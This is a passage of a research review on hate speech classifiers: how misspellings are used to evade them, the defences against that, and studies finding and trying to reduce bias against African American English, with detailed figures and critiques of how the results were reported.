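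Gröndahl's program changed the text without using the classifier's output, so a model that kept more of the original signal did better. Pruthi's program could search for the most damaging change. A word-based model replaces most misspellings of a word with the same placeholder, so they have the same effect. But each misspelling is a different input to a character-based model or BERT, which gives the attacker many more chances to find one that works.

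What a website's users can see determines which result matters more for it. A user who can see live scores can search as Pruthi's program did, while one who learns only that a post has disappeared gets far fewer attempts. Hosseini and colleagues proposed temporarily blocking users after several failed posts, which would make searching harder still.

Jigsaw later adopted a character-level design. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that works on the bytes that encode each character, with no fixed vocabulary. In tests that replaced up to half the letters in English comments, the new model outperformed its rivals at every level of alteration, although every model got worse as the alterations increased. Jigsaw released the model in December 2021 for ten additional languages, but the launch did not affect languages that Perspective already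 supported, such as English.

### Training on altered texts

Developers can also add misspelled examples to the training data, which works best when the changes are predictable. Gröndahl's digit substitutions followed a fixed scheme, and training on them raised the LSTM's F1 from 19 to 71 percent, slightly above its score on unaltered tweets. Training on swapped letters raised it from 40 to 66 percent. The same method barely helped word-based models when the spaces were missing, because each run-together tweet was a new "word" that was unlikely to appear again.

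In Kurita's tests, training BERT on altered comments as a defence raised its recall on altered Wikipedia comments from 60 to 77 percent, but F1 only from 60 to 61 percent. These figures imply that precision fell from about 59 to 51 percent, so the retrained model caught more disguised toxicity partly by flagging more harmless comments. On unaltered comments, F1 fell from 69 to 65 percent.

These conditions were also favourable because the training and test texts contained the same kinds of alteration, whereas real users can invent new ones. Pruthi's search for the most damaging change showed how much this matters, as training on misspelled reviews raised BERT's accuracy only from 46 to 47 percent.

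### Correcting the spelling first

Pruthi and colleagues had more success with a separate program that guesses the intended words before the text reaches the classifier. For each word, the program receives the first letter, the last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between them, so swapping inner letters doesn't change its input. It then uses the surrounding words to predict the correct one. The program raised BERT's accuracy under one-letter attacks from 46 to 75 percent, compared with 67 percent for an ordinary spell checker.

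The most accurate corrector was not the best defence. The researchers tried different ways of handling words that the program could not recognise. Consulting a second, larger model gave the fewest wrong words, about 7 in 100, but replacing every unrecognised word with "a" protected BERT better, despite getting about 11 in 100 wrong. They explained this with a measure called sensitivity:

Sensitivity = the average of (number of different inputs that reach the classifier / number of altered versions tried)

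Replacing unknown words with "a" turns many different misspellings into the same word, so an attacker has fewer options. But it also discards correctly spelled words that the program doesn't recognise. On a different task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, this method lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text from 89 to 84 percent because it replaced correctly spelled names.

Kurita and colleagues built a corrector into the classifier. They trained a network to recover original words from altered ones using both letters and context, since "duck" may be a bird or a disguised swear word. Before any training on altered comments or tweets, a classifier built on this network had slightly higher recall than BERT against their combined attack on the tweets, 39 percent to 34. On the Wikipedia comments, both had a recall of about 60 percent. When they trained both models on altered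 texts and averaged the predictions, recall on the Wikipedia comments rose to 80 percent and F1 reached 63 percent, the highest of any system they tried against that attack.

### When unusual spelling is dialect

*Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction* (2019) tested spelling correction on 571 tweets as a step before hate speech detection. Its method treated words outside a reference list as errors and replaced them with words from the model's vocabulary. This rule would probably change AAE more than White-aligned English. The dictionary that Blodgett and colleagues used lacked most of the words typical of each, but considerably more of those typical of AAE.

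The changes could remove or distort meaning. Pruthi's best-protected version might replace "sumn" ("something") with "a", and a corrector that picks the most similar dictionary word might turn "iont" ("I don't") into "font". Blodgett and colleagues found that AAE writers used "thoe", from "though", to comment on what they had just said, as in a tweet admiring someone's outfit. Even an accurate correction to "though" makes this use harder to tell from the ordinary one.

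Eisenstein (2013), in *What to do about bad language on the internet*, had already questioned whether unusual spelling needs correcting. People often choose it to convey tone or identity, or to represent their own speech. Eisenstein cites a study that found no significant difference in literacy between people who used non-standard words in text messages and people who did not. Correction also requires someone to choose the standard, and it can change the meaning. For example, replacing "bro" with "brother" might suggest the writer is addressing a relative. Eisenstein still saw value in studying spelling variation to make language technology more robust.

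A filter that treats unusual spelling as suspicious could do more harm than one that corrects it. Blodgett and colleagues found that the spellings most typical of AAE tweets include swear words with some letters replaced, which such a filter could easily mistake for attempts at evasion. Training on altered texts could accidentally produce such a filter. Kurita's team altered words associated with toxicity, so odd spellings would have been more common in toxic training comments than in harmless ones. Gröndahl's team altered both hateful and harmless training texts, which makes a classifier less likely to treat a misspelling as a sign of hate.

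The harm to AAE writers is an inference, because Gröndahl, Pruthi and Kurita did not compare their results by dialect. Spelling correction might help some writers by making a harmless AAE post look more like the White-aligned English in the training data. Researchers could test this by running harmless tweets in both varieties through a classifier, with and without the corrector, and comparing the false positive rates.

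## African American English is found to be flagged more often, 2019

In 2019 two teams tested whether training on the early Twitter collections makes classifiers mistake AAE for abuse. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, by Sap, Card and colleagues, studied the labels in Davidson's and Founta's collections and the errors of classifiers trained on them. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, compared five collections, including the one Davidson had helped build two years earlier. Both teams found that classifiers flagged AAE tweets more often than White-aligned ones, in many comparisons about twice as often. It is harder to establish how much of that gap is error, because neither team had tweets with reliable labels for both dialect and abuse.

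### Guessing a tweet's dialect from its words

Twitter accounts don't usually state their owners' race or dialect, so both teams relied on a model that Blodgett and colleagues had built to infer dialect from where people tweet. Blodgett's team trained it on 59.2 million tweets sent from known locations in the United States in 2013. For each tweet, they looked up the percentages of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 residents. They averaged these percentages over each user's tweets to get a rough guide to the neighbourhoods where that person spent time.

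The researchers could have counted a word as AAE whenever it came mostly from Black neighbourhoods. But neighbours don't all write alike, and one person may use AAE in some tweets and not in others. The model therefore scores each tweet separately. It assigns every word in the tweet to one of four categories, one for each census group, with these odds:

Chance of a category ∝ (how common the word is in that category) × (the category's share of the tweet's other words, blended with its share of the author's neighbourhoods)

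The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The model repeats this 300 times for all the tweets, and each round updates the word counts used in the next. A tweet's AAE score is the share of its words that end up in the category associated with Black neighbourhoods, so a tweet from such a neighbourhood can still get a low score. Sap's team counted a tweet as AAE if its score was above 80 percent.

The model uses only single words, so grammar provides a partly independent check. Blodgett and colleagues found the habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", about 12 times as often in tweets by users with high AAE scores as in tweets by White-aligned users. "Gone" for the future was 14 times as common, and "done" for a completed action was 9 times as common. Of 31 spellings that earlier studies had linked to AAE pronunciation, all leaned towards the AAE category except "brotha", which seems to have passed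 into general use.

### From annotators' labels to classifiers' errors

Sap and colleagues first compared the AAE scores with the annotators' labels. In Davidson's 2017 collection, the AAE score had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive", where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In Founta's 2018 collection, its correlation with "abusive" was 0.35. These correlations don't show that the annotators were wrong, because they could also arise if the keyword searches had picked up AAE tweets that really were offensive.

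The team then trained a neural network on each collection and tested it on the 15 percent of tweets held back from training. The table gives the error rates by dialect, taking the annotators' labels as correct.

| Collection | Error | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson 2017 | Classifier wrongly chose "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson 2017 | Classifier wrongly chose "hate speech" | 0.8% | 3.8% |
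| Davidson 2017 | Classifier wrongly chose "neither" | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta 2018 | Classifier wrongly chose "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta 2018 | Classifier wrongly chose "hateful" | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Founta 2018 | Classifier wrongly chose "normal" | 4.2% | 30.5% |

Each rate is a share of the tweets to which annotators had given some other label. For example, among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier called 46.3 percent of the AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of the White-aligned ones. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) rebuilt Sap's classifier, which wrongly flagged, for example, a tweet in Founta's collection whose author was hungry and dirty and would "need dat shower and dem calories".

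Both collections were selected partly for abuse, so Sap's team also ran the classifiers on two sets of more ordinary tweets: Blodgett's, and 5.4 million tweets from a survey that Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar (2018) describe in *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text*. The survey participants had stated their own race, so that comparison did not need the dialect model. The table gives the average probability that each classifier assigned to its main label for bad language.

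| Label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets | African American authors | White authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Offensive" (trained on Davidson 2017) | 38.7% | 18.5% | 20.0% | 13.5% |
| "Abusive" (trained on Founta 2018) | 24.6% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 7.4% |

The probabilities were a little over twice as high for AAE tweets as for White-aligned tweets, and about 1.5 times as high for self-identified African Americans as for white authors.

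Perspective showed a similar tendency when the team tested it in December 2018. It gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95 percent and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6 percent. Its scores had a correlation of 0.45 with the AAE scores across Founta's collection, but only 0.06 on a random sample of Blodgett's tweets. Their correlation with African American authorship in the survey tweets was 0.04. Perspective's scores for ordinary tweets therefore had little to do with dialect overall, although there could still be a large gap among the few tweets that scored high enough for a site to delete.

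In *Google's Hate Speech Detection A.I. Has a Racial Bias Problem* (Vanian, 2019), Jigsaw's chief operating officer, Dan Keyserling, welcomed the research and said the company was working with the team to improve its technology. He did not say whether Jigsaw would adopt the remedy the researchers had tested.

### What the summaries left out

The gap in flagging lay mainly in the milder label, but many readers learned of these results from news reports that merged the labels. A Vox article quoted in Mozilla's *AI trained to identify hate speech* describes the models as more likely to flag tweets by African Americans "as offensive or hateful", and Fox News used the same wording. In the 2017 collection, the label "hate speech" had a slightly negative correlation with AAE (−0.06), and the classifier wrongly applied it to White-aligned tweets more often than to AAE tweets. In Founta's collection,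 "hateful" had a positive correlation with AAE of 0.14, which fell to 0.05 when the researchers left out tweets containing the n-word with the "-a" ending.

The summaries also tend to omit the errors that favoured White-aligned tweets. The first classifier classified as harmless 7.9 percent of the White-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled offensive or hateful, but only 1.1 percent of the AAE ones. The second labelled as "normal" 30.5 percent of the abusive, hateful or spam tweets in White-aligned English, compared with 4.2 percent of those in AAE. A site that corrected only the over-flagging of AAE would still let through a larger share of the abuse in White-aligned English.

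The best-known figure, 46 percent, is also the least reliable. The University of Washington's Allen School (2019), where most of the team worked, presented it as the share of inoffensive AAE tweets that a tool had flagged by mistake. But the calculation counts every tweet outside the "offensive" category as non-offensive, including tweets that annotators had labelled hate speech. The 46 percent can therefore include hate speech that the classifier mislabelled as "offensive", as well as harmless tweets. The Allen School also wrongly attributed the labels in the two collections to software used by Twitter, when crowd workers had supplied them.

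Most of the "non-offensive" AAE test tweets had probably been labelled hate speech. Sap's classifier labelled 94.3 percent of the AAE test tweets correctly. Together with the error rates in the first table, this implies that about 8 percent of them were outside the "offensive" category. Xia and colleagues divided the collection in the same way and found that annotators had labelled only 49 of the AAE test tweets, less than 3 percent, as neither offensive nor hateful. If the two test sets were alike, nearly two thirds of the "non-offensive" AAE tweets carried the hate speech label, and the 46 percent figure doesn't measure how often the classifier flagged harmless AAE.

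Xia measured the same error at 38 percent. For the classifier trained on Founta's tweets, Xia measured it at 21 percent, compared with Sap's 26 percent. Founta's collection is a firmer basis for comparison because about 29 percent of its AAE test tweets had no abusive or hateful label.

Later papers often simplify this finding. For example, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that AAE tweets were "up to two times more likely to be labelled offensive" but does not mention that the hate speech label followed a different pattern.

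### Telling annotators who probably wrote a tweet

Sap and colleagues also tested whether annotators judge AAE tweets differently when they know more about the author. They took 1,351 tweets from the two collections, about 350 of them in AAE according to the Allen School, and recruited three separate groups of workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Five workers from each group judged each tweet. The first group saw only the tweet, the second saw the tweet and its likely dialect, and the third saw the tweet and its author's likely race, which the researchers inferred from the dialect. All workers were asked whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

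The researchers scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. These are the averages for AAE tweets.

| Information shown | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Tweet and likely race | 0.44 | 0.25 |

Information about dialect or race significantly reduced the first score, but only information about race significantly reduced the second. In its summary, the Allen School mistook the averages for percentages of tweets. The share of "yes" answers to the first question fell from 42.5 percent to 33.1 percent with dialect information and to 30.1 percent with race information.

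The instructions told workers in both informed groups that the "-a" form of the n-word and the ending "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. One set also used a Black author's tweet containing the n-word as an example of a harmless post. Some of the fall may therefore have come from workers following instructions. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of knowing who wrote the tweet.

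About 75 percent of the workers were white, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that outsiders' judgements of AAE are easy to shift, but it does not show how AAE speakers would have labelled the tweets. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, adds that telling annotators an author's race can encourage their prejudices instead of suppressing them.

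### Five datasets and two keywords

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber looked for the same gap in the three large collections and two more: 6,909 tweets labelled by feminist and anti-racism activists for Waseem, and 20,360 tweets labelled for harassment by Golbeck and colleagues. They trained a word-based logistic regression classifier on each collection. They then repeatedly drew two samples of 1,000 tweets, one from 1.1 million tweets by users who wrote mostly in AAE and the other from 14.5 million by users who wrote mostly in White-aligned English. They compared how often each classifier applied its labels to the two samples.

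They expected White-aligned tweets to contain more real racism, since African Americans are often its targets. Two of the collections had a separate label for racism, but the classifiers trained on them almost never used it, probably because most of the racist examples were about Muslims. Nearly every other label had a higher rate for AAE tweets. In the table, a ratio of 2 means that the classifier applied the label to AAE tweets twice as often as to White-aligned tweets. The last two columns compare only tweets that contain a particular word.

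| Training data | Label | AAE | White-aligned | Ratio, all tweets | Ratio, n-word ("-a") | Ratio, "b*tch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Waseem's activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Davidson 2017 | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Davidson 2017 | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
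| Founta | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The activists' labels produced as large a gap as most of the other labels did, so choosing annotators committed to anti-racism did not prevent it.

The hate speech result for Davidson's collection seems to conflict with Sap's finding that the label had no positive correlation with AAE, but the two teams compared different tweets. Nearly every tweet in the collection contains a term from a list of supposed hate words, whatever its dialect. In ordinary tweets, AAE writers use some of those terms much more often, so a classifier that reacts to them labels more AAE tweets as hateful.

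Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber compared tweets containing the same word to check whether vocabulary alone explained the gap. The n-word appeared in about 2.25 percent of the AAE tweets and 0.15 percent of the White-aligned ones, and "b*tch" appeared in 1.7 and 0.5 percent respectively. With the word held constant, most of the gaps shrank and some reversed. The researchers conclude that the disparities "tend to persist", but for some classifiers the comparison could hardly have shown a gap. The one trained on Davidson's tweets labelled more than 99 percent of the tweets containing the n-word as hateful or offensive in both varieties. This still affected AAE writers more, because they used the word about fifteen times as often.

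According to the published rates, tweets containing either word account for at most about 2 percentage points of the 10.8-point gap in the "offensive" label. At least four fifths of the gap must come from other features of the tweets, which could include other swear words as well as harmless AAE vocabulary. Later studies tried to separate the two.

### Whether AAE tweets are more abusive on average

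Nobody had labelled the ordinary tweets for abuse, so a higher rate of flags doesn't by itself prove a higher rate of mistakes. Sap and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume the average tweet is not inherently more toxic in one dialect than in another. They add that checking this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms about profanity. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber say they cannot rule out that real differences in abuse explain their results.

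Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar found a little evidence against the assumption. African American users' tweets scored slightly higher for anger, with a correlation of 0.12. But those scores came from another automatic tool, which could have misread AAE in the same way as the hate speech classifiers.

A rough calculation shows how wrong the assumption would have to be to explain the gap. Founta and colleagues estimated that no single kind of abuse makes up more than about 3 percent of tweets. Suppose that 3 percent of White-aligned tweets are abusive and that the classifier trained on Founta's collection finds them all. It labels 8.0 percent of White-aligned tweets abusive, so the other 5 percentage points are mistakes. It labels 17.8 percent of AAE tweets abusive. For it to be wrong equally often about harmless tweets in both varieties, about 13 percent of AAE tweets would have to be abusive, more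 than four times the White-aligned rate. A modest difference in real abuse could explain some of the gap, but not most of it.

The tests within the labelled collections avoid the assumption because they compare the classifier's output with annotators' labels, but those labels may be biased too. Xia and colleagues argue that this makes the false positive rates for AAE too low, because if annotators wrongly labelled a harmless AAE tweet as offensive and the classifier agreed, its error counted as a correct result. Their reasoning is sound if annotators did judge AAE too harshly, but it doesn't prove that they did.

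### A dialect model that depends on words

*Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech* (Huang, Xing and colleagues, 2020) objects to grouping authors by their text, because the dialect model and the classifiers both work from the words in a tweet. If the same words raise both scores, some correlation between AAE and "offensive" is inevitable.

Sap's team had partly anticipated this. They recalculated the correlations, each time leaving out all tweets that contained a particular word. The results held, except the one for "hateful" in Founta's collection. This rules out a single word as the cause of the results that held, but not a group of words. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) went further by controlling for types of vocabulary, grammar and overall meaning in interviews and in posts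 from Twitter and YouTube. It still found bias against AAE expressions in most of the tools it tested.

Huang and colleagues used a face-analysis program to estimate authors' race from their profile photos rather than their text. They trained four classifiers on English tweets from Waseem's and Founta's collections. The false positive rates for white and non-white authors differed by only 1 to 6 percentage points, depending on the classifier. The published measure doesn't show which group had the higher rate. The n-word and "b*tch" were more closely associated with white authors in these tweets, the opposite of what Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber had found.

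This is the most serious evidence against a large gap, but the comparison puts Black authors in one group with Asian and Latino authors, so it could miss a problem that affects mainly AAE. It also treats the annotators' labels as correct, so it misses any harmless AAE tweets that they labelled hateful. The photo program makes mistakes too. In a check of 50 English-language users, it agreed with human judges about race 90 percent of the time.

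The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* recommends having people label the dialect of tweets rather than a model, which may have learned stereotypes from Twitter. Researchers have often continued to use models. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), for example, again uses Blodgett's model, so its results have the same weaknesses and are not fully independent confirmation.

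### Dialect is a weak guide to race

In the survey data, a tweet's AAE score had a correlation of only 0.21 with its author being African American, yet news reports often described AAE tweets as tweets "by African Americans". Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar point to several problems with inferring race from the census, including that people who share their location are not typical Twitter users and may tweet far from home.

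Even a model that works would be expected to show a low correlation for single tweets. Many African Americans rarely or never write in AAE, those who do don't use it in every tweet, and a tweet of about nine words offers little evidence. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar trained a model on Blodgett's scores and averaged its output over all of a user's tweets. The average was higher for a random African American user than for a random user who was not African American 80 percent of the time, an AUC of 0.80.

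The weak link with race limits what the larger ratio means. Being "twice as likely" to be labelled offensive applies to tweets with strongly AAE wording, not to everything Black people write. The survey data give a better estimate for Black users, about 1.5 times the rate for white users, but they cover only 374 African Americans, all of whom had agreed to share their Twitter accounts with researchers. The smaller ratio makes sense if classifiers react to AAE wording, since only some of these people's tweets would contain it.

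### When "offensive" means swearing

The "offensive" label in the 2017 collection covered swearing that attacked nobody, so a classifier that gives this label to a friendly AAE tweet containing a swear word is correct under that definition. The correlation of 0.42 may therefore mostly reflect that AAE tweets in the collection contained more of the words that annotators associated with the label.

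Davidson and his earlier co-authors had created the "offensive" category to protect such tweets, by giving annotators an alternative to calling them hate speech. Other researchers objected in 2018 that nobody should label the n-word offensive, because it is so common among AAE speakers. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber accept that African Americans should not be penalized for using the word, but reply that removing the label would leave open how to treat cases where a white user directs it at a Black user.

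The definition matters less for the other collections. Founta's annotators reserved "abusive" for strongly impolite, rude or hurtful language, and Golbeck's annotators labelled harassment, yet classifiers trained on either collection flagged AAE tweets more often. The definition also matters little to an AAE speaker whose friendly post is removed for swearing, even if the label was correct.

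## Explaining and reducing the dialect gap, 2020–2025

The 2019 studies showed that classifiers flag AAE tweets more often than White-aligned ones, but did not identify which features of the tweets are responsible. Over the next few years, some researchers tested possible causes, including swearing, grammar and annotators' prejudices. Others tried to reduce the gap by changing how a classifier learns. Most of these methods left much of the gap in place, largely because they kept the old labels.

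### Replacing the swear words

Harris and colleagues replaced swear words in AAE tweets with milder words to test whether classifiers' decisions changed. They trained one BERT classifier on Davidson's 2017 collection and another on Founta's, then ran both on 50,000 tweets that Blodgett's dialect model had scored at 90 percent AAE or higher. They edited about 6,000 of these tweets, using replacements with similar meanings, such as "butt" for "ass" and "man" for the n-word.

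| Training data and label | All 50,000 AAE tweets | The 6,000 with swear words | The same 6,000, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson 2017, "offensive" | 28.5% | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Davidson 2017, "hate speech" | 0.9% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Founta, "abusive" | 19.9% | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta, "hateful" | 5.4% | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Harris and colleagues sum this up as a reduction of roughly 20 to 30 percent. Combining each classifier's two labels measures the change better, because some tweets only moved from "hateful" to "abusive". The share with either label fell from 99 to 66 percent for the first classifier and from 96 to 57 percent for the second, so swear words account for between a third and two fifths of the flags on these tweets. Both classifiers still flagged some tweets without swear words, such as "Nah you my man bruh".

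Imperfect editing explains some of the remaining flags. In a check of 50 edited tweets, only 78 percent were free of swear words and had kept their meaning. The researchers had started from a standard list of swear words that lacked many common in AAE, and they added missing words by hand. Milder wording also occasionally led to a harsher label, with the second classifier moving 217 tweets from "abusive" to "hateful" after the edits.

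Bose, Pandey and Fund (2023) repeated the swear word experiment in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*. Harris's team had not published its code, and Bose and colleagues could not recreate its list of replacement words exactly. Their classifiers also flagged the edited tweets less often, but the size of the drop depended heavily on which replacements they used. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than the figure of 20 to 30 percent.

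Neither team's result shows how much of the gap between AAE and White-aligned English comes from swearing, because Harris and colleagues did not run the experiment on White-aligned tweets. The edited tweets made up about 12 percent of the AAE sample, so by a rough calculation, editing them would lower the share of all 50,000 tweets flagged from 29 to 25 percent for one classifier and from 25 to 21 percent for the other. The true effect of swearing is probably larger, since the researchers could not reword every tweet that contained it. Still, the result fits Davidson and colleagues' 2019 finding that the gap usually shrinks, but persists, among tweets containing the same keyword.

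Harris and colleagues also looked for four kinds of AAE grammar: auxiliary verbs such as "finna" ("about to"), the habitual "be", markers before the verb such as "ain't", and double negatives and similar constructions. The first classifier labelled between 25 and 29 percent of the tweets containing each kind as offensive, about the same as in the whole sample. Because the whole sample was in AAE, this comparison can't show whether AAE grammar raises a tweet's score compared with standard grammar. The researchers recommend comparing each construction with its standard equivalent.

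### Annotators' beliefs

Annotators' attitudes to Black people could also have affected the labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested this by asking American annotators about their beliefs as well as their opinions of posts. In the first of two studies, 641 people rated the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in AAE, and five contained swearing, with no overlap between the groups. The participants also answered questions from the Modern Racism Scale, which measures resentment of racial minorities and denial that racial inequality exists.

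Participants with higher scores on this scale rated the anti-Black posts as much less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and much less racist (−0.57). For the AAE posts, the scale correlated only weakly with ratings of racism (0.09) and not significantly with ratings of offensiveness. Squaring the correlations shows that racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in how racist participants found the anti-Black posts, but less than 1 percent for the AAE posts. The paper's abstract mentions both findings in one sentence without giving their sizes, so a reader could easily take them to be equally strong.

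In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts in a setup closer to how researchers build real training datasets. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. This time the AAE posts could also contain swearing. Conservatives rated the AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did, and the difference was especially large for racism ratings of posts containing the n-word with the "-a" ending. Annotators with more racist beliefs tended to rate the AAE posts as more offensive, but the link fell just short of statistical significance.

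The researchers had expected white annotators to judge AAE more harshly than Black annotators, but found no significant difference in either study. Recruiting more Black annotators might therefore do little by itself. Sap and colleagues suggest recruiting people who speak AAE or who know that its typical words are not inherently toxic. They note that opinions of AAE also vary among Black Americans.

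These weak correlations don't rule out bias in the labels, because a correlation can only show differences between annotators. If nearly all annotators misread the same AAE expressions in the same way, the labels would be wrong but the correlation would be close to zero.

The team also compared Perspective's scores with the ratings from the second study. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. For AAE posts, Perspective's scores agreed slightly more with white annotators' ratings than with Black annotators' ratings. Both differences fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers call this part a pilot study. Perspective's scores for AAE posts also agreed more with the ratings of annotators who believed there is one correct way to use English,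 a clearer result than the difference by race.

Outsiders can mistake friendly talk among LGBTQ people for hostility, as they can with AAE speakers. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, draw on research into "mock impoliteness", playful rudeness that LGBTQ people use with one another and that helps them cope with hostility from others. They warn that scoring toxicity without considering this purpose can work against the designers' intentions.

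### Giving some training tweets more weight

One way to reduce bias is to make the exceptions count for more. Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020), in *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media*, looked for two-word phrases that nearly always appeared with the same label. They measured each phrase's bias as follows:

Bias of a phrase towards a label = total weight of the tweets with both the phrase and the label / total weight of all tweets with the phrase

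Suppose ten tweets contain a phrase and annotators labelled nine of them offensive. If every tweet has a weight of 1, the phrase has a bias of 0.9 towards "offensive". Raising the weight of the one harmless tweet to 9 lowers the bias to 0.5. The researchers used a program to find weights that kept such biases low across all phrases without becoming too large. They then trained BERT so that a mistake on a tweet with a weight of 9 counted nine times as much as a mistake on a tweet with a weight of 1. The method works without identifying which tweets are in AAE.

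To test it, they ran classifiers on 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 White-aligned tweets. The table gives the average probability each classifier assigned to a label, first for AAE and then for White-aligned tweets. The Waseem data combine two overlapping collections.

| Training data and label | Before: AAE / White-aligned | Ratio | After: AAE / White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem, "racism" | 4.9% / 0.5% | 10.6 | 2.8% / 0.7% | 3.7 |
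| Waseem, "sexism" | 16.2% / 5.5% | 2.9 | about 24% / 9.2% | 2.6 |
| Davidson 2017, "hate speech" | 5.8% / 2.6% | 2.2 | 4.3% / 3.1% | 1.4 |
| Davidson 2017, "offensive" | 36% / 14.3% | 2.5 | 19.3% / 10.6% | 1.8 |

Every ratio fell, and the average probability of "offensive" for AAE tweets nearly halved. But AAE tweets became more likely to be labeled "sexism", and that ratio fell because the probability rose even faster for White-aligned tweets.

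The method also lowered average F1 from 91 to 86 percent on Davidson's tweets and from 81 to 78 percent on Waseem's. These drops may overstate the loss in performance, because false cues also help classify test tweets from the same collection as the training tweets.

Mozafari and colleagues acknowledge that substantial bias remained. They suggest that the AAE tweets contained wording absent from the training collections, so the new weights could not correct for it.

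### Hiding the dialect from the classifier

Xia and colleagues tried to stop the classifier from using dialect at all. Their system has three parts. An encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers, a classifier uses the numbers to judge whether the tweet is abusive, and an "adversary" uses the same numbers to guess whether it is in AAE. Training alternates between two steps. The adversary first gets better at guessing the dialect, and then the encoder and classifier change to reduce this total:

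Total error = α × error in judging abuse + (1 − α) × error in keeping the adversary's guess at 50 percent

If the adversary can do no better than a coin toss, the numbers no longer reveal the dialect. The setting α balances the two goals. The researchers chose 0.05, which puts most of the weight on hiding the dialect. With a much larger α, accuracy on new tweets dropped sharply, and with an α near zero the system could not learn to detect abuse.

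On Founta's collection, the share of AAE tweets wrongly labelled abusive fell from 20.9 to 17.7 percent, while overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On 20,000 ordinary AAE tweets, which the researchers assumed were all harmless, the share fell from 16.4 to 14.3 percent.

With training on Davidson's collection, the share of AAE tweets wrongly labelled offensive instead rose from 38.3 to 42.6 percent. Xia and colleagues argue that the collection has too few AAE tweets labelled harmless to judge the method fairly. That may explain the size of the rise, but the method didn't help on the 20,000 ordinary tweets either, where the rate went from 23.7 to 24.3 percent.

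The system never fully hid the dialect. The adversary's accuracy fell by at most about 10 percentage points, and when training continued beyond six to eight rounds, the classifier became much worse at detecting abuse. The classifier evidently needed some of the same numbers that revealed the dialect.

### Sending AAE tweets to a specialist

Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, built a system that uses a tweet's dialect instead of hiding it. A general BERT classifier first checks every tweet. If it flags a tweet that Blodgett's model rates as at least 60 percent AAE, a second classifier makes the final decision. Because the second classifier receives only flagged tweets, it can remove flags but not add them. To build it, the researchers trained BERT to fill in missing words in unlabelled AAE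 tweets, then trained it on the AAE tweets in the labelled collections.

The false positive rate for AAE fell from 22.9 to 18.3 percent on Founta's tweets and from 30.0 to 27.7 percent on about 134,000 tweets pooled from four collections. F1 hardly changed in either case. These are small improvements from tiny samples. The Founta test set contained only 17 AAE tweets that annotators labelled harmless, so the specialist prevented fewer than one false positive per run, on average over ten runs. On the pooled data, the system still wrongly flagged harmless AAE tweets about five times as often as harmless White-aligned ones.

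The researchers also tried a method that penalises a classifier for giving the two dialects different patterns of scores. It did badly on most of the data. On Founta's tweets, for example, it reduced accuracy from 94 to 82 percent.

Halevy and colleagues then examined all 17 AAE tweets that their system had misclassified in one test run. They judged that the annotators, not the system, had been wrong about six of them. In five of those six, the annotators had labelled a harmless tweet as toxic. More worryingly, the specialist cleared two tweets attacking Black people that the general classifier had correctly flagged, because the dialect model had misidentified them as AAE. Treating AAE more leniently can therefore let through racist posts that resemble it.

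### Filtering tweets or changing their labels

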